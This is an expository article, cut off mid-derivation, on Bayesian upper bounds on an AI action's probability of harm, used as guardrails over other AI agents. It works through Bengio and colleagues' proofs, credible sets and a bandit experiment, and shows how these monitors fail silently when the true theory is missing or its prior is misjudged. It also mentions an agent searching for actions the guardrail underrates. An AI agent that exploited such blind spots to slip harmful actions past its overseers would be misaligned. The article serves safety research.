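# Bayesian bounds on the risk of harm when the true theory is missing or has zero prior probability

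## Theories, priors and the ways the truth can be missing

A Bayesian harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that an action will cause harm, which a system can compute without knowing which theory of the world is true. The system starts with a collection of theories and a probability for each. It observes data, keeps the theories that the data support, and judges each proposed action by the most pessimistic of them. If the true theory is among those kept, the true probability of harm is no higher than the pessimistic estimate. AI researchers have proposed such bounds as a safety check on powerful systems. Their proofs require the true theory to be in the collection from the start, with a probability above zero. Statisticians call the true theory's presence in the collection realizability, and say the collection is misspecified if the theory is missing.

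### Judging an action without the true theory

In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes a robot facing two doors, with two theories that both fit everything it has observed. Under the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing much happens if it goes right. If the theories are equally likely and the robot picks one at random to act on, half the time it picks the second theory and goes left for cake. Half of those times the theory is wrong, so people die with probability one quarter. A robot that considers both theories goes right, because neither theory predicts deaths there.

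Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that determines whether another system's action is admissible in its context, for instance by rejecting actions whose estimated harm exceeds a threshold. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. In a majority vote, the others may outvote that member. Taking the highest harm probability on the committee avoids underestimating the risk, because it is at least as high as the correct member's figure. This holds however wrong the other members are, as long as the committee includes the correct one.

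Developers cannot test an AI system in every context, and passing the tests guarantees nothing about the contexts they left out. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI" to provide quantitative guarantees instead. Their scheme has a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world), a safety specification (a description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Bengio and colleagues fit their guardrail into this scheme. Their world model is a probability distribution over theories, their specification is a yes-or-no variable for harm, and their verifier checks whether an upper bound on the probability of harm is low enough. The British research agency ARIA has funded a similar programme. Nora Ammann,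 in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that the programme now focuses on verification tools and societal resilience, because international agreement on deploying AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. An upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing, remains one of its example specifications.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A theory, for present purposes, is a probability distribution over observations that also assigns a probability of harm to each action in context. The candidate set, written $\mathcal{M}$, is the collection of theories that the system considers. The true theory, $\tau^*$, is the distribution that in fact generates the observations and harms. Before any data arrive, each theory $\tau$ in the set has a prior probability $P(\tau)$. As Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, explain, a prior may reflect subjective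 belief, expert judgement or historical information, or it may be vague on purpose. The likelihood $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability that the theory gives to the data $D$ that the system went on to observe. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the theory after the data:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{M}} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}$$

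An artificial coin example shows the arithmetic. Under theory A, the coin is fair and a certain action has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. Under theory B, the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the action has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm. The prior probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Ten tosses then produce eight heads. The probability of that sequence is $0.5^{10}$, about 0.00098, under A and $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, about 0.0067, under B, which is 6.9 times as much. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.00088 for A and 0.00067 for B, and dividing B's figure by the sum of the two gives B a posterior probability of 0.43.

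The average of the two theories' harm estimates, weighted by posterior probability, is a little under 14 per cent. The pessimistic estimate is B's 30 per cent. A guardrail with a threshold of 20 per cent would allow the action if it used the average and block it if it used the pessimistic estimate.

How fast data separate two theories depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures the average log-likelihood per observation that a theory loses to the true theory:

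$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \parallel \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \tau^*}\left[\log \frac{P_{\tau^*}(Z)}{P_\tau(Z)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If B is the true theory of the coin, its log odds against A rise by an average of $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5)$, or 0.193 nats, per toss. Over ten tosses the average rise is 1.93 nats, and $e^{1.93}$ is the factor of 6.9 from the worked update, because eight heads in ten is the proportion that B predicts. Bengio and colleagues state the general result that, when observations are independent draws from the true theory, its log posterior odds against a rival start at the log prior odds and rise on average by the KL divergence with each observation.

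The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the theory assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under the truth. It also depends on which distribution is the true one: if the coin were fair, B would lose 0.223 nats per toss to A, slightly more than A loses to B when B is true.

### Why a prior of zero never recovers

Now suppose that B is true, but the prior gives A probability 1 and B probability 0. A hundred tosses produce eighty heads, a result about 235 million times as probable under B as under A. B's posterior is still zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior. More data do not help, because the posterior after these tosses becomes the prior for the next ones. A's posterior stays at 1, and the guardrail continues to estimate the chance of harm at 1 per cent.

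The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the principle that probabilities of 0 and 1 should be kept for statements that are logically false or logically true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was to leave a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. That would be enough in the coin case. If theory B had a prior of one in a million, it would be about 235 times as probable as A after the hundred tosses.

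Even a designer who follows Cromwell's rule for every theory on the list cannot apply it to a theory that nobody has written down.

### Four ways to lose the true theory

The assumption behind the harm bounds can fail, or seem to fail, in four ways.

- (a) The true theory is outside the candidate set.
- (b) The candidate set contains the true theory, but its prior is zero.
- (c) The candidate set is continuous, so every single theory has prior mass zero, though the region around the true theory has positive mass.
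- (d) The true theory has a positive prior, but a smaller one than the designer assumed.

Omitting the true theory and listing it with prior zero lead to the same posterior. A theory with prior zero adds nothing to the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so a designer could delete it and every other theory would keep the same posterior, whatever the data. A guardrail built on that posterior would make the same decisions either way. The two cases differ only in how they can be repaired, since a designer can replace a zero prior with a positive one, but somebody has to come up with an omitted theory first.

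The posterior alone does not reveal either situation, because the probabilities of the remaining theories sum to one however badly they all fit the data. The exception is when every theory with a positive prior gives the data probability zero, which makes the denominator in Bayes' rule zero and the posterior undefined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses a similar problem with queries. If a guardrail has to estimate harm given a scenario whose probability is effectively zero, the conditional estimate is undefined. The paper suggests rejecting queries whose premise falls below a small probability threshold, especially where harm could result.

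Even when the prior is sound, approximation error can leave out the true theory. In practice a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and it may give almost no probability to a theory that the exact posterior favours. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio calls this a missing mode and regards it as the most serious danger among approximation errors, because missing theories can make the guardrail confidently wrong about harm, while spurious ones only make it too cautious. Sampling more theories from the network does not reveal the problem, since the network almost never produces the missing theory. More computation could in principle find it by searching among theories to which the network gives little probability. But if a theory has zero prior probability, no amount of computation on the exact posterior can recover it.

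Under a continuous prior, every single theory has prior probability zero, but the posterior can still concentrate around the true one. Suppose the candidate set contains every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. The prior probability that the chance is exactly 0.8 is zero, but the interval from 0.75 to 0.85 has prior probability 0.1. That interval holds about 79 per cent of the posterior after eighty heads in a hundred tosses, and more than 99.9 per cent after eight hundred in a thousand. If a designer instead gives the whole interval zero prior probability, its posterior probability stays at zero however many tosses are observed, because Bayes' rule can only raise a probability that starts above zero. A bound whose formula uses the prior probability of the single true theory is of no use for continuous sets, since that probability is zero, and it needs restating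 in terms of regions.

In the remaining case, the true theory has a prior that is positive but too small. Designers can be wrong about their own prior because they choose a rule and do not inspect its result for every theory, least of all for the true one, which they cannot identify. Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit in a theory's description. A designer might guess that the true theory takes three bits to describe and so has a prior of about one in eight, when it takes twenty and has a prior of about one in a million.

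The harm bound for data that need not be independent depends on the designer's guess at the true theory's prior. It uses a credible set at level $\alpha$, which includes a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$. A designer who believes the prior is one in eight and tolerates a failure probability of 0.05 may choose any $\alpha$ below 0.00625, say 0.005. Suppose that B is the true theory in the coin example, but its prior is really one in a million. B then starts outside the credible set, and if heads come up at the rate B predicts, it takes about 45 tosses to enter. Until then the guardrail relies on A's harm estimate of 1 per cent when the true figure is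 30 per cent. B does eventually enter the set, unlike a theory with prior zero, but by then the guardrail may have allowed actions it should have blocked.

### M-closed, M-complete and M-open problems

Statisticians classify problems by how the true model relates to the list of candidate models, using terms that go back to José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's work of 1994. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines three cases. In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list, but the researchers do not know which one it is. In an M-complete problem, the true model exists but is not on the list. The researchers have a fuller model that represents their actual beliefs, but they work with the list because it is easier to compute or communicate. In an M-open problem, the researchers know that the true model is not on the list, but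 they cannot write it down because it is too difficult or because they lack the time, expertise or computing power.

Papers define "M-open" and "M-complete" differently. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) reserves "M-open" for a data-generating process that nobody can conceptualise, and acknowledges that the definitions are not entirely settled. On that stricter reading, a researcher who could describe the truth but lacks the time faces an M-complete problem. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) distinguishes the two by whether anyone has formulated an acceptable model of their beliefs. It warns that treating an M-open problem as M-complete may yield an approximation to a "true" model that does not exist.

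The proofs of the harm bounds assume an M-closed setting, in which the candidate set includes the true theory. A set that lists the true theory with prior zero is also formally M-closed, but the proofs don't cover it, so including the true theory is not enough. When the set omits the true theory, the problem is M-complete if the designer could have written down a fuller model, and M-open otherwise. In an M-complete problem, the designer can at least run the fuller model on some dangerous cases and compare its harm estimates with the guardrail's, but in an M-open problem the designer has no such model.

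If no listed model is true, it is unclear what a prior over those models means. *Discrimination for Two Way Models with Insurance Application* (2010) says that assigning a probability to a model makes sense only in the M-closed setting, where the true model is on the list. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges a perceived logical tension but proceeds on the assumption that the user is comfortable with such a prior. This may be acceptable in economics, since economists can treat the weights as a way to combine forecasts and check the forecasts afterwards. The harm bounds, however, require the prior probability of the true theory, which is the $P(\tau^*)$ in the condition on $\alpha$, and useful weights on false theories do not provide it.

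One response is to make a more modest claim. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, defines safety relative to the Bayesian posterior and acknowledges that the posterior can be mistaken "under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". Its theorems concern the risk that training produces a predictor with hidden goals. They do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, which the paper describes as a separate question.

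## The harm bound when the true theory is in the set

Bengio and colleagues presented their harm bounds at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The bounds assume a Bayesian oracle, a system that can compute the exact posterior over theories and the probability of harm from an action under each theory. Building one may be the harder task, as a co-author acknowledged when introducing the paper on an online forum. The co-author described their aim as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to "a formal proof of safety".

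Given such an oracle, the proofs are short. One version covers observations drawn independently from the true theory, and the other covers observations that may depend on earlier ones. Both assume that the candidate set is countable, meaning that its members can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. Both also assume that the true theory has positive prior probability, which Bengio (2024), in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls "a sufficiently broad prior".

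### Independent observations

Suppose that the observations are independent draws from $\tau^*$, that no two theories in the set are the same distribution, and that $P(\tau^*) > 0$. Then, by Proposition 3.1 of Bengio and colleagues, with probability one the posterior of $\tau^*$ tends to 1 as data accumulate, the posterior of every other theory tends to 0, and $\tau^*$ always has the largest posterior in the set after some number of observations $N$.

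The proof applies a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob assumed that the true theory is drawn at random from the prior and that the data are then drawn from that theory. He proved that the posterior then converges on the true theory with probability one. The posterior may never converge on some theories even if they are true, but the prior must give these exceptions a total probability of zero. This is the first step that uses the true theory's positive prior mass. A theory with a prior of 0.01 cannot be an exception, because the exceptions would then have a total probability of at least 0.01. A theory with a prior of zero can be, and the paper includes a coin example in which the posterior never converges for that reason. The second part of the proposition follows from the first, because no other theory can have as high a posterior as $\tau^*$ once the posterior of $\tau^*$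 exceeds one half.

To get from the posterior to harm, write $h_\tau(x)$ for the probability of harm that theory $\tau$ gives to an action in its context, $x$. For independent data, the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ is the one with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, $P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau(x)$. Proposition 3.3 is the harm bound: after $N$ observations, the cautious theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability. Its proof takes one line:

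$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}(x)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $\tau^*$ has the largest posterior by then, and the right-hand one holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h_{\tilde\tau}(x) \ge h_{\tau^*}(x)$. Positive prior mass is necessary here too, because if $\tau^*$ had a prior of zero, it would never have the largest posterior, and the last step would divide by zero.

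In the coin example from the previous section, theory A has a fair coin and a 1 per cent chance of harm, and theory B has a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and a 30 per cent chance of harm. B is the cautious theory whenever its posterior is more than one thirtieth of A's. If B is true and has a prior of 0.1, the guardrail uses the correct figure of 30 per cent before the first toss. If A is true, the guardrail starts out too cautious, but at the average rate of learning B stops being the cautious theory after five or six tosses, and the estimate falls to 1 per cent.

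The rule does worse if B is true and has a prior of one in a million. At the average rate of learning, A is then the cautious theory for the first 54 tosses, and the guardrail estimates the chance of harm at 1 per cent throughout. This is consistent with Proposition 3.3, which covers only the period after $N$. $N$ depends on which theory is true and on the particular observations that arrive, and nobody can determine it from the data. Bengio and colleagues note that the central limit theorem would give rates of convergence if the variances of the log-likelihood ratios had a common finite upper limit. Without such an assumption, the proposition guarantees only that the guardrail will be safe eventually, which is a weak assurance for a system that has to judge actions from its first day.

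### Dependent observations

An AI agent rarely sees independent data. It chooses its actions in the light of what it has already observed, and those actions affect what it observes next. For this setting, Bengio and colleagues treat a theory as a distribution over whole sequences of observations. They also drop the requirement that all theories be distinct. (They number the theories and write $P(i^*)$ for the prior of the true one, which is the $P(\tau^*)$ used here.)

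The posterior no longer necessarily concentrates on the true theory. If a rival makes the same predictions as the true theory for every observation after the tenth, later data cannot distinguish them. The proofs therefore show only that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far below its prior.

The argument uses an idea from the mathematics of gambling. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe a martingale as the wealth of a gambler betting at fair odds. Whatever has happened so far, the gambler's expected wealth after the next bet equals their present wealth. A supermartingale is the gambler's wealth when the odds are fair or worse, so their expected wealth after the next bet is at most their present wealth.

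Lemma 4.1 says that the inverse of the true theory's posterior, $W_t = 1/P(\tau^* \mid z_{1:t})$, is a supermartingale when the data come from $\tau^*$. Here $z_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ observations. A large $W_t$ is bad news, since it means that the system has nearly given up on the truth. By Bayes' rule, if the next observation is $z$, the new value is

$$W_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid z_{1:t})\,P_\tau(z \mid z_{1:t})}{P(\tau^* \mid z_{1:t})\,P_{\tau^*}(z \mid z_{1:t})}$$

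To find the expected value, multiply this by the true probability of $z$, which is $P_{\tau^*}(z \mid z_{1:t})$, and add up over every $z$ that is possible under the true theory. The true probability cancels the same term in the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t}] = W_t \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid z_{1:t}) \sum_{z:\,P_{\tau^*}(z \mid z_{1:t})>0} P_\tau(z \mid z_{1:t}) \;\le\; W_t$$

The inner sum is at most 1 because it adds up some or all of the probabilities in one distribution. The posterior weights in the outer sum add up to 1. The expected value is lower than $W_t$ only if some rival with positive posterior gives positive probability to outcomes that cannot happen under the true theory.

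In the coin example, suppose that B is true and has a prior of 0.1, so that $W_0$ is 10. Heads would raise B's posterior to 0.151 and lower $W$ to 6.625. Tails would lower the posterior to 0.043 and raise $W$ to 23.5. The true probability of heads is 0.8, so the expected value of $W$ after the flip is $0.8 \times 6.625 + 0.2 \times 23.5 = 10$, which equals $W_0$.

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in this position has little chance of ever becoming rich. Ville's inequality says that for a supermartingale that never goes below zero, and for any target $\lambda > 0$,

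$$\Pr\left(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \lambda\right) \le \frac{W_0}{\lambda}$$

Suppose a gambler starts with wealth $W_0$ and plans to stop as soon as her wealth reaches $\lambda$. No bet has a positive expected gain, so her expected final wealth is at most $W_0$. She ends with at least $\lambda$ if she reaches the target and at least zero otherwise, so her expected final wealth is at least $\lambda$ times the probability of reaching it. That probability is therefore at most $W_0/\lambda$. For example, someone who starts with £10 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £200.

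The inequality covers all times at once. This matters for a guardrail, which checks action after action, because a 5 per cent chance of failure at each separate check could make at least one failure nearly certain over a long run. Ramdas and colleagues explain that statisticians value the inequality for a similar reason. If a researcher looks at the data after every batch and stops when the result looks significant, an ordinary test becomes invalid, but one built on a supermartingale remains valid.

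Proposition 4.2 applies Ville's inequality with $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability the designer will tolerate. Since $W_0$ is $1/P(\tau^*)$, the right-hand side is $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. For theory B with a prior of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, this lower bound is 0.005, and a fall below it corresponds to the gambler turning £10 into more than £200. The proof requires a positive prior because the gambler must start with a finite sum. If $P(\tau^*)$ is zero, $W_0$ is one divided by zero, so Ville's inequality gives no bound.

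Bengio and colleagues prove that no better floor of this form is available in general, using two theories that differ only in the probability they give the first observation. That observation is a 1 with probability $\delta$ under the true theory and with certainty under the rival. Under both theories, every later observation is a fair coin toss. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05. With probability 0.05 the first observation is a 1, and the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.000505, just above the floor of 0.0005 in Proposition 4.2. The posterior then never changes, because both theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations.

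### From the posterior to a bound on harm

Proposition 4.3 turns the floor into a limit on harm. As long as the posterior of $\tau^*$ stays at or above $\delta P(\tau^*)$,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) = \frac{P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}(x)}{P(\tau^* \mid D)} \le \frac{P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}(x)}{\delta P(\tau^*)} \le \max_{\tau}\frac{P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau(x)}{\delta P(\tau^*)}$$

The last step holds because the true theory is one of those over which the maximum runs. The right-hand side is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, as in Proposition 3.3, multiplied by $1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the multiplier is 2,000. Suppose that the leading theory has a posterior of 0.9 and puts the chance of harm at one in a thousand. The bound is then at least 1.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to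 fall below 20 per cent, every theory in the set would need a product below 0.0001. If the true theory has a prior of zero, the bound is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Bengio and colleagues recommend the credible set instead. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The table shows an invented example with five theories.

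| Theory | Posterior | Share of mass at or above its rank | Harm estimate | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2% | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.063 | 5% | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 40% | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 90% | 0.009 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$ the set contains the top three theories, and the highest harm estimate among them is 5 per cent. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.02 adds theory 4 and raises the highest estimate to 40 per cent. At $\alpha = 0.005$ the set contains all five theories, and the highest estimate is 90 per cent. The rule from Proposition 3.3, which takes the theory with the largest product, would choose theory 4. The posterior average of the harm estimates is 3.6 per cent.

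Proposition 4.4 is the guarantee from the previous section, that the true theory always stays in the credible set with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$. By Proposition 4.2, the true theory's posterior stays at or above $\delta P(\tau^*)$ with that probability, and so above $\alpha$. The combined posterior of the theories ranked at or above it can't exceed 1, so its share is above $\alpha$ too. Proposition 4.5 then follows at once. If the true theory is in the set, the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true one:

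$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} h_\tau(x)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ is the credible set. Unlike Proposition 4.3, this bound has no multiplier, and unlike Proposition 3.3, it holds from the first observation. It also holds for all actions and contexts at once, because whether the true theory is in the set does not depend on which action the agent proposes. An agent that searched through millions of actions for one that the guardrail underrates would find none, so long as the true theory was in the set and the oracle was exact.

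For a prior of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0005. The set is then finite but may be large. The theory ranked $n$th has a posterior no greater than the average of the top $n$, so its share of their total is at most $1/n$, and it can qualify only if $n$ is at most $1/\alpha$. An $\alpha$ just under 0.0005 therefore allows up to about 2,000 theories. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding them is computationally harder than estimating the posterior. The guardrail would also have to search the set for the theory that predicts the highest probability of harm each time the agent proposed an action.

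If the true theory has a prior of zero, the condition becomes $\alpha < 0$, which no permitted value of $\alpha$ satisfies. Setting $\alpha$ to exactly zero would make every theory on the list qualify, including those with prior zero, but the data would no longer rule any of them out. The guardrail would evaluate each action using whichever listed theory gives it the highest probability of harm, and it would still not account for a true theory missing from the list.

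### The imitator behind the credible set

The credible set and the argument that the true theory stays inside it come from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The system in that paper learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and forms a credible set at level $\alpha$. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to the demonstrator taking that action. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 when the models disagree, and the system uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator to act instead. To be cautious, this system underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, whereas the harm guardrail overestimates how likely an action is to cause harm.

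They used the same supermartingale to prove that the true model stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1 - \alpha/P(\tau^*)$. They advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior probability.

A smaller $\alpha$ puts more models in the set, which leads to more disagreement and more questions. In theory, the number of questions could be enormous. The paper's bound on questions applies to the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and it grows with $1/\alpha^3$. For a prior of 0.01 and an $\alpha$ of 0.0005, the bound is about 19 trillion times the number of available actions.

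In practice, the system needed far less help in the one toy problem that Cohen and colleagues simulated. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks the features of restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly depart from their tastes. The system had about half a million models to choose from, including the true one, as the theorems require, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 would have called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

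The harm guardrail has no demonstrator to ask and can only reject actions. Bengio and colleagues do not prove a limit on how often it rejects harmless ones. They list this as an open problem, since a simple theory might fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict that safe actions are dangerous.

### Choosing α without knowing the prior of the truth

The designer does not know which theory is true, so she cannot look up the $P(\tau^*)$ in the condition on $\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues name this as one of the two main weaknesses of their results. The other is the assumption that the model class includes the truth. They say the designer has to estimate the prior of the true model, and that they have no general guidance on how to do it.

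The theorem's guarantee weakens if a designer overestimates the prior of the true theory. Suppose she believes this prior is 0.01, tolerates a failure probability of 0.05, and sets $\alpha$ to 0.0004 to leave some margin. If her belief is right, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 96 per cent. If the real prior is 0.001, the guarantee drops to 60 per cent. If it is 0.0004 or lower, there is no guarantee, because $1 - \alpha/P(\tau^*)$ is then zero or negative.

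The guardrail's outputs don't reveal this failure, which is case (d) in the previous section. The credible set always contains at least one theory, so the guardrail returns a harm estimate whether or not the true theory is in the set.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the designer collects data before relying on the system and treats the resulting posterior as the new prior. The true theory's share may grow very quickly if many theories make clearly different predictions about those data, but it hardly changes if nearly all the rivals agree with the true theory. The designer still has to guess the true theory's new share, though it may be much larger than the original.

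Statisticians have a version of the credible set that requires $P(\tau^*)$ to be above zero but doesn't require the designer to guess its value. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses the ratio of a theory's prior to its posterior. For the true theory, this ratio is $P(\tau^*)$ times $W_t$, so it starts at 1 whatever the prior is. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So if the designer keeps every theory whose posterior is more than $\delta$ times its prior, the true theory will stay in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

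Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tested their method on an urn of 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red, drawing balls without putting them back. A prior that gave almost no weight to the true numbers made the confidence set wider, but the set remained valid.

In the coin example, this rule would fix the problem of the small prior. Even if B has a prior of one in a million, the set includes it from the start, so the guardrail uses B's harm estimate of 30 per cent before the first toss. If the coin is fair, B drops out after 13 or 14 tosses at the average rate.

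The drawback is that a theory's low prior no longer counts against it. A theory leaves the set only when it predicts the data much worse than the posterior-weighted average of all the theories does. Suppose a far-fetched theory with a prior of $10^{-30}$ matches the best theory on every observation but predicts disaster from some action nobody has tried. It would stay in the set forever and block that action. The credible set of Bengio and colleagues would exclude this theory because its posterior is so small. That set can be less cautious because it relies on the designer's opinion of which theories are too improbable to worry about, so it fails when the true theory is one of them.

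### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, a standard test in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Each of the 10 arms had a list of ten features, all either 0 or 1, which the agent could see. The rewards also depended on a vector of ten zeros and ones that was hidden from the agent. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where its feature list and the hidden vector both had a 1, and each reward varied around that average with a variance of 1.

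Each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors corresponds to a theory. At the start of every episode, the computer drew the true vector uniformly at random, and the agent began with a uniform prior over all 1,024. The agent chose arms at random but favoured those with higher expected reward, updated its posterior after each reward, and continued for up to 25 steps.

The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so pulling an arm whose average was exactly at the threshold would set off an explosion half the time. The arms with the highest average rewards were therefore the most dangerous. They wanted the setup to imitate situations in which a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

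They compared four guardrails, each of which rejected any arm whose estimated chance of explosion was above a cutoff $C$:

- one used the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm (Proposition 3.3);
- one used the highest estimate in the credible set (Proposition 4.5);
- one used the posterior average;
- one cheated by using the true vector.

If a guardrail rejected all ten arms, the episode ended. A later design by Bengio and colleagues compares each output with abstaining, and withholds the output if it raises the predicted log odds of harm by a set amount or more.

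Over 10,000 episodes, the agent with the cheating guardrail almost never died when $C$ was small enough. At $C = 0.1$ it died many times, even though the guardrail's estimates were exactly right. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times in a row has about a 93 per cent chance of dying. A bound on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a long series of actions unless the cutoff accounts for the series' length.

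With the posterior average, the agent also never died at small cutoffs. At larger cutoffs, it died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

The credible-set guardrail's behavior depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near 0, the set was large and the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at the more permissive cutoffs. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it rarely rejected an arm and deaths were frequent. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ and high $\alpha$ the agent began to die too early to benefit. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the posterior average. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the credible set with a low $\alpha$. The proposition's assumptions did not hold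 in this setting, since the data were not independent and some hidden vectors produced identical rewards.

So caution had a real drawback here, and at moderate settings the credible set showed no clear advantage over simple averaging. The theorem does not cover those settings. Each vector had a prior of 1/1,024, so a failure probability of 0.05 requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and for any $\alpha$ above 1/1,024 the guarantee is empty. Before any data arrive, all the vectors are tied, and a credible set with $\alpha = 0.1$ contains only ten of them, so whether it includes the true vector depends on how the program breaks ties.

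In a test of how tight the bound was, an agent chose arms uniformly at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths. For larger values of $\alpha$, the highest estimate in the credible set was above the true chance of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. This high overall success rate came from the less dangerous arms. For the arms that matter most, those with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate.

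In all these episodes, the agent knew the number of features, the form of the rewards and the threshold for an explosion. The true vector was always one of its 1,024 candidates, and its prior matched the distribution from which the computer drew that vector. The experiment therefore tests how much caution reduces the agent's reward when the assumptions about the candidate set and the prior hold, and it does not test misspecification.

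## Where the posterior goes when the true theory is absent

If the true theory is missing from the candidate set or has zero prior probability, the whole posterior must go to one or more false theories. For a finite candidate set and independent observations, the law of large numbers determines which ones.

Take two false theories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. By Bayes' rule, after observations $z_1, \dots, z_t$,

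$$\log\frac{P(\tau_1 \mid D)}{P(\tau_2 \mid D)} = \log\frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{P_{\tau_1}(z_i)}{P_{\tau_2}(z_i)}$$

Each observation adds one term to the sum. The terms are independent draws from one distribution, so their average tends to their expected value under the true theory, which is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P_{\tau_1}(Z)}{P_{\tau_2}(Z)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \parallel \tau_2) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \parallel \tau_1)$$

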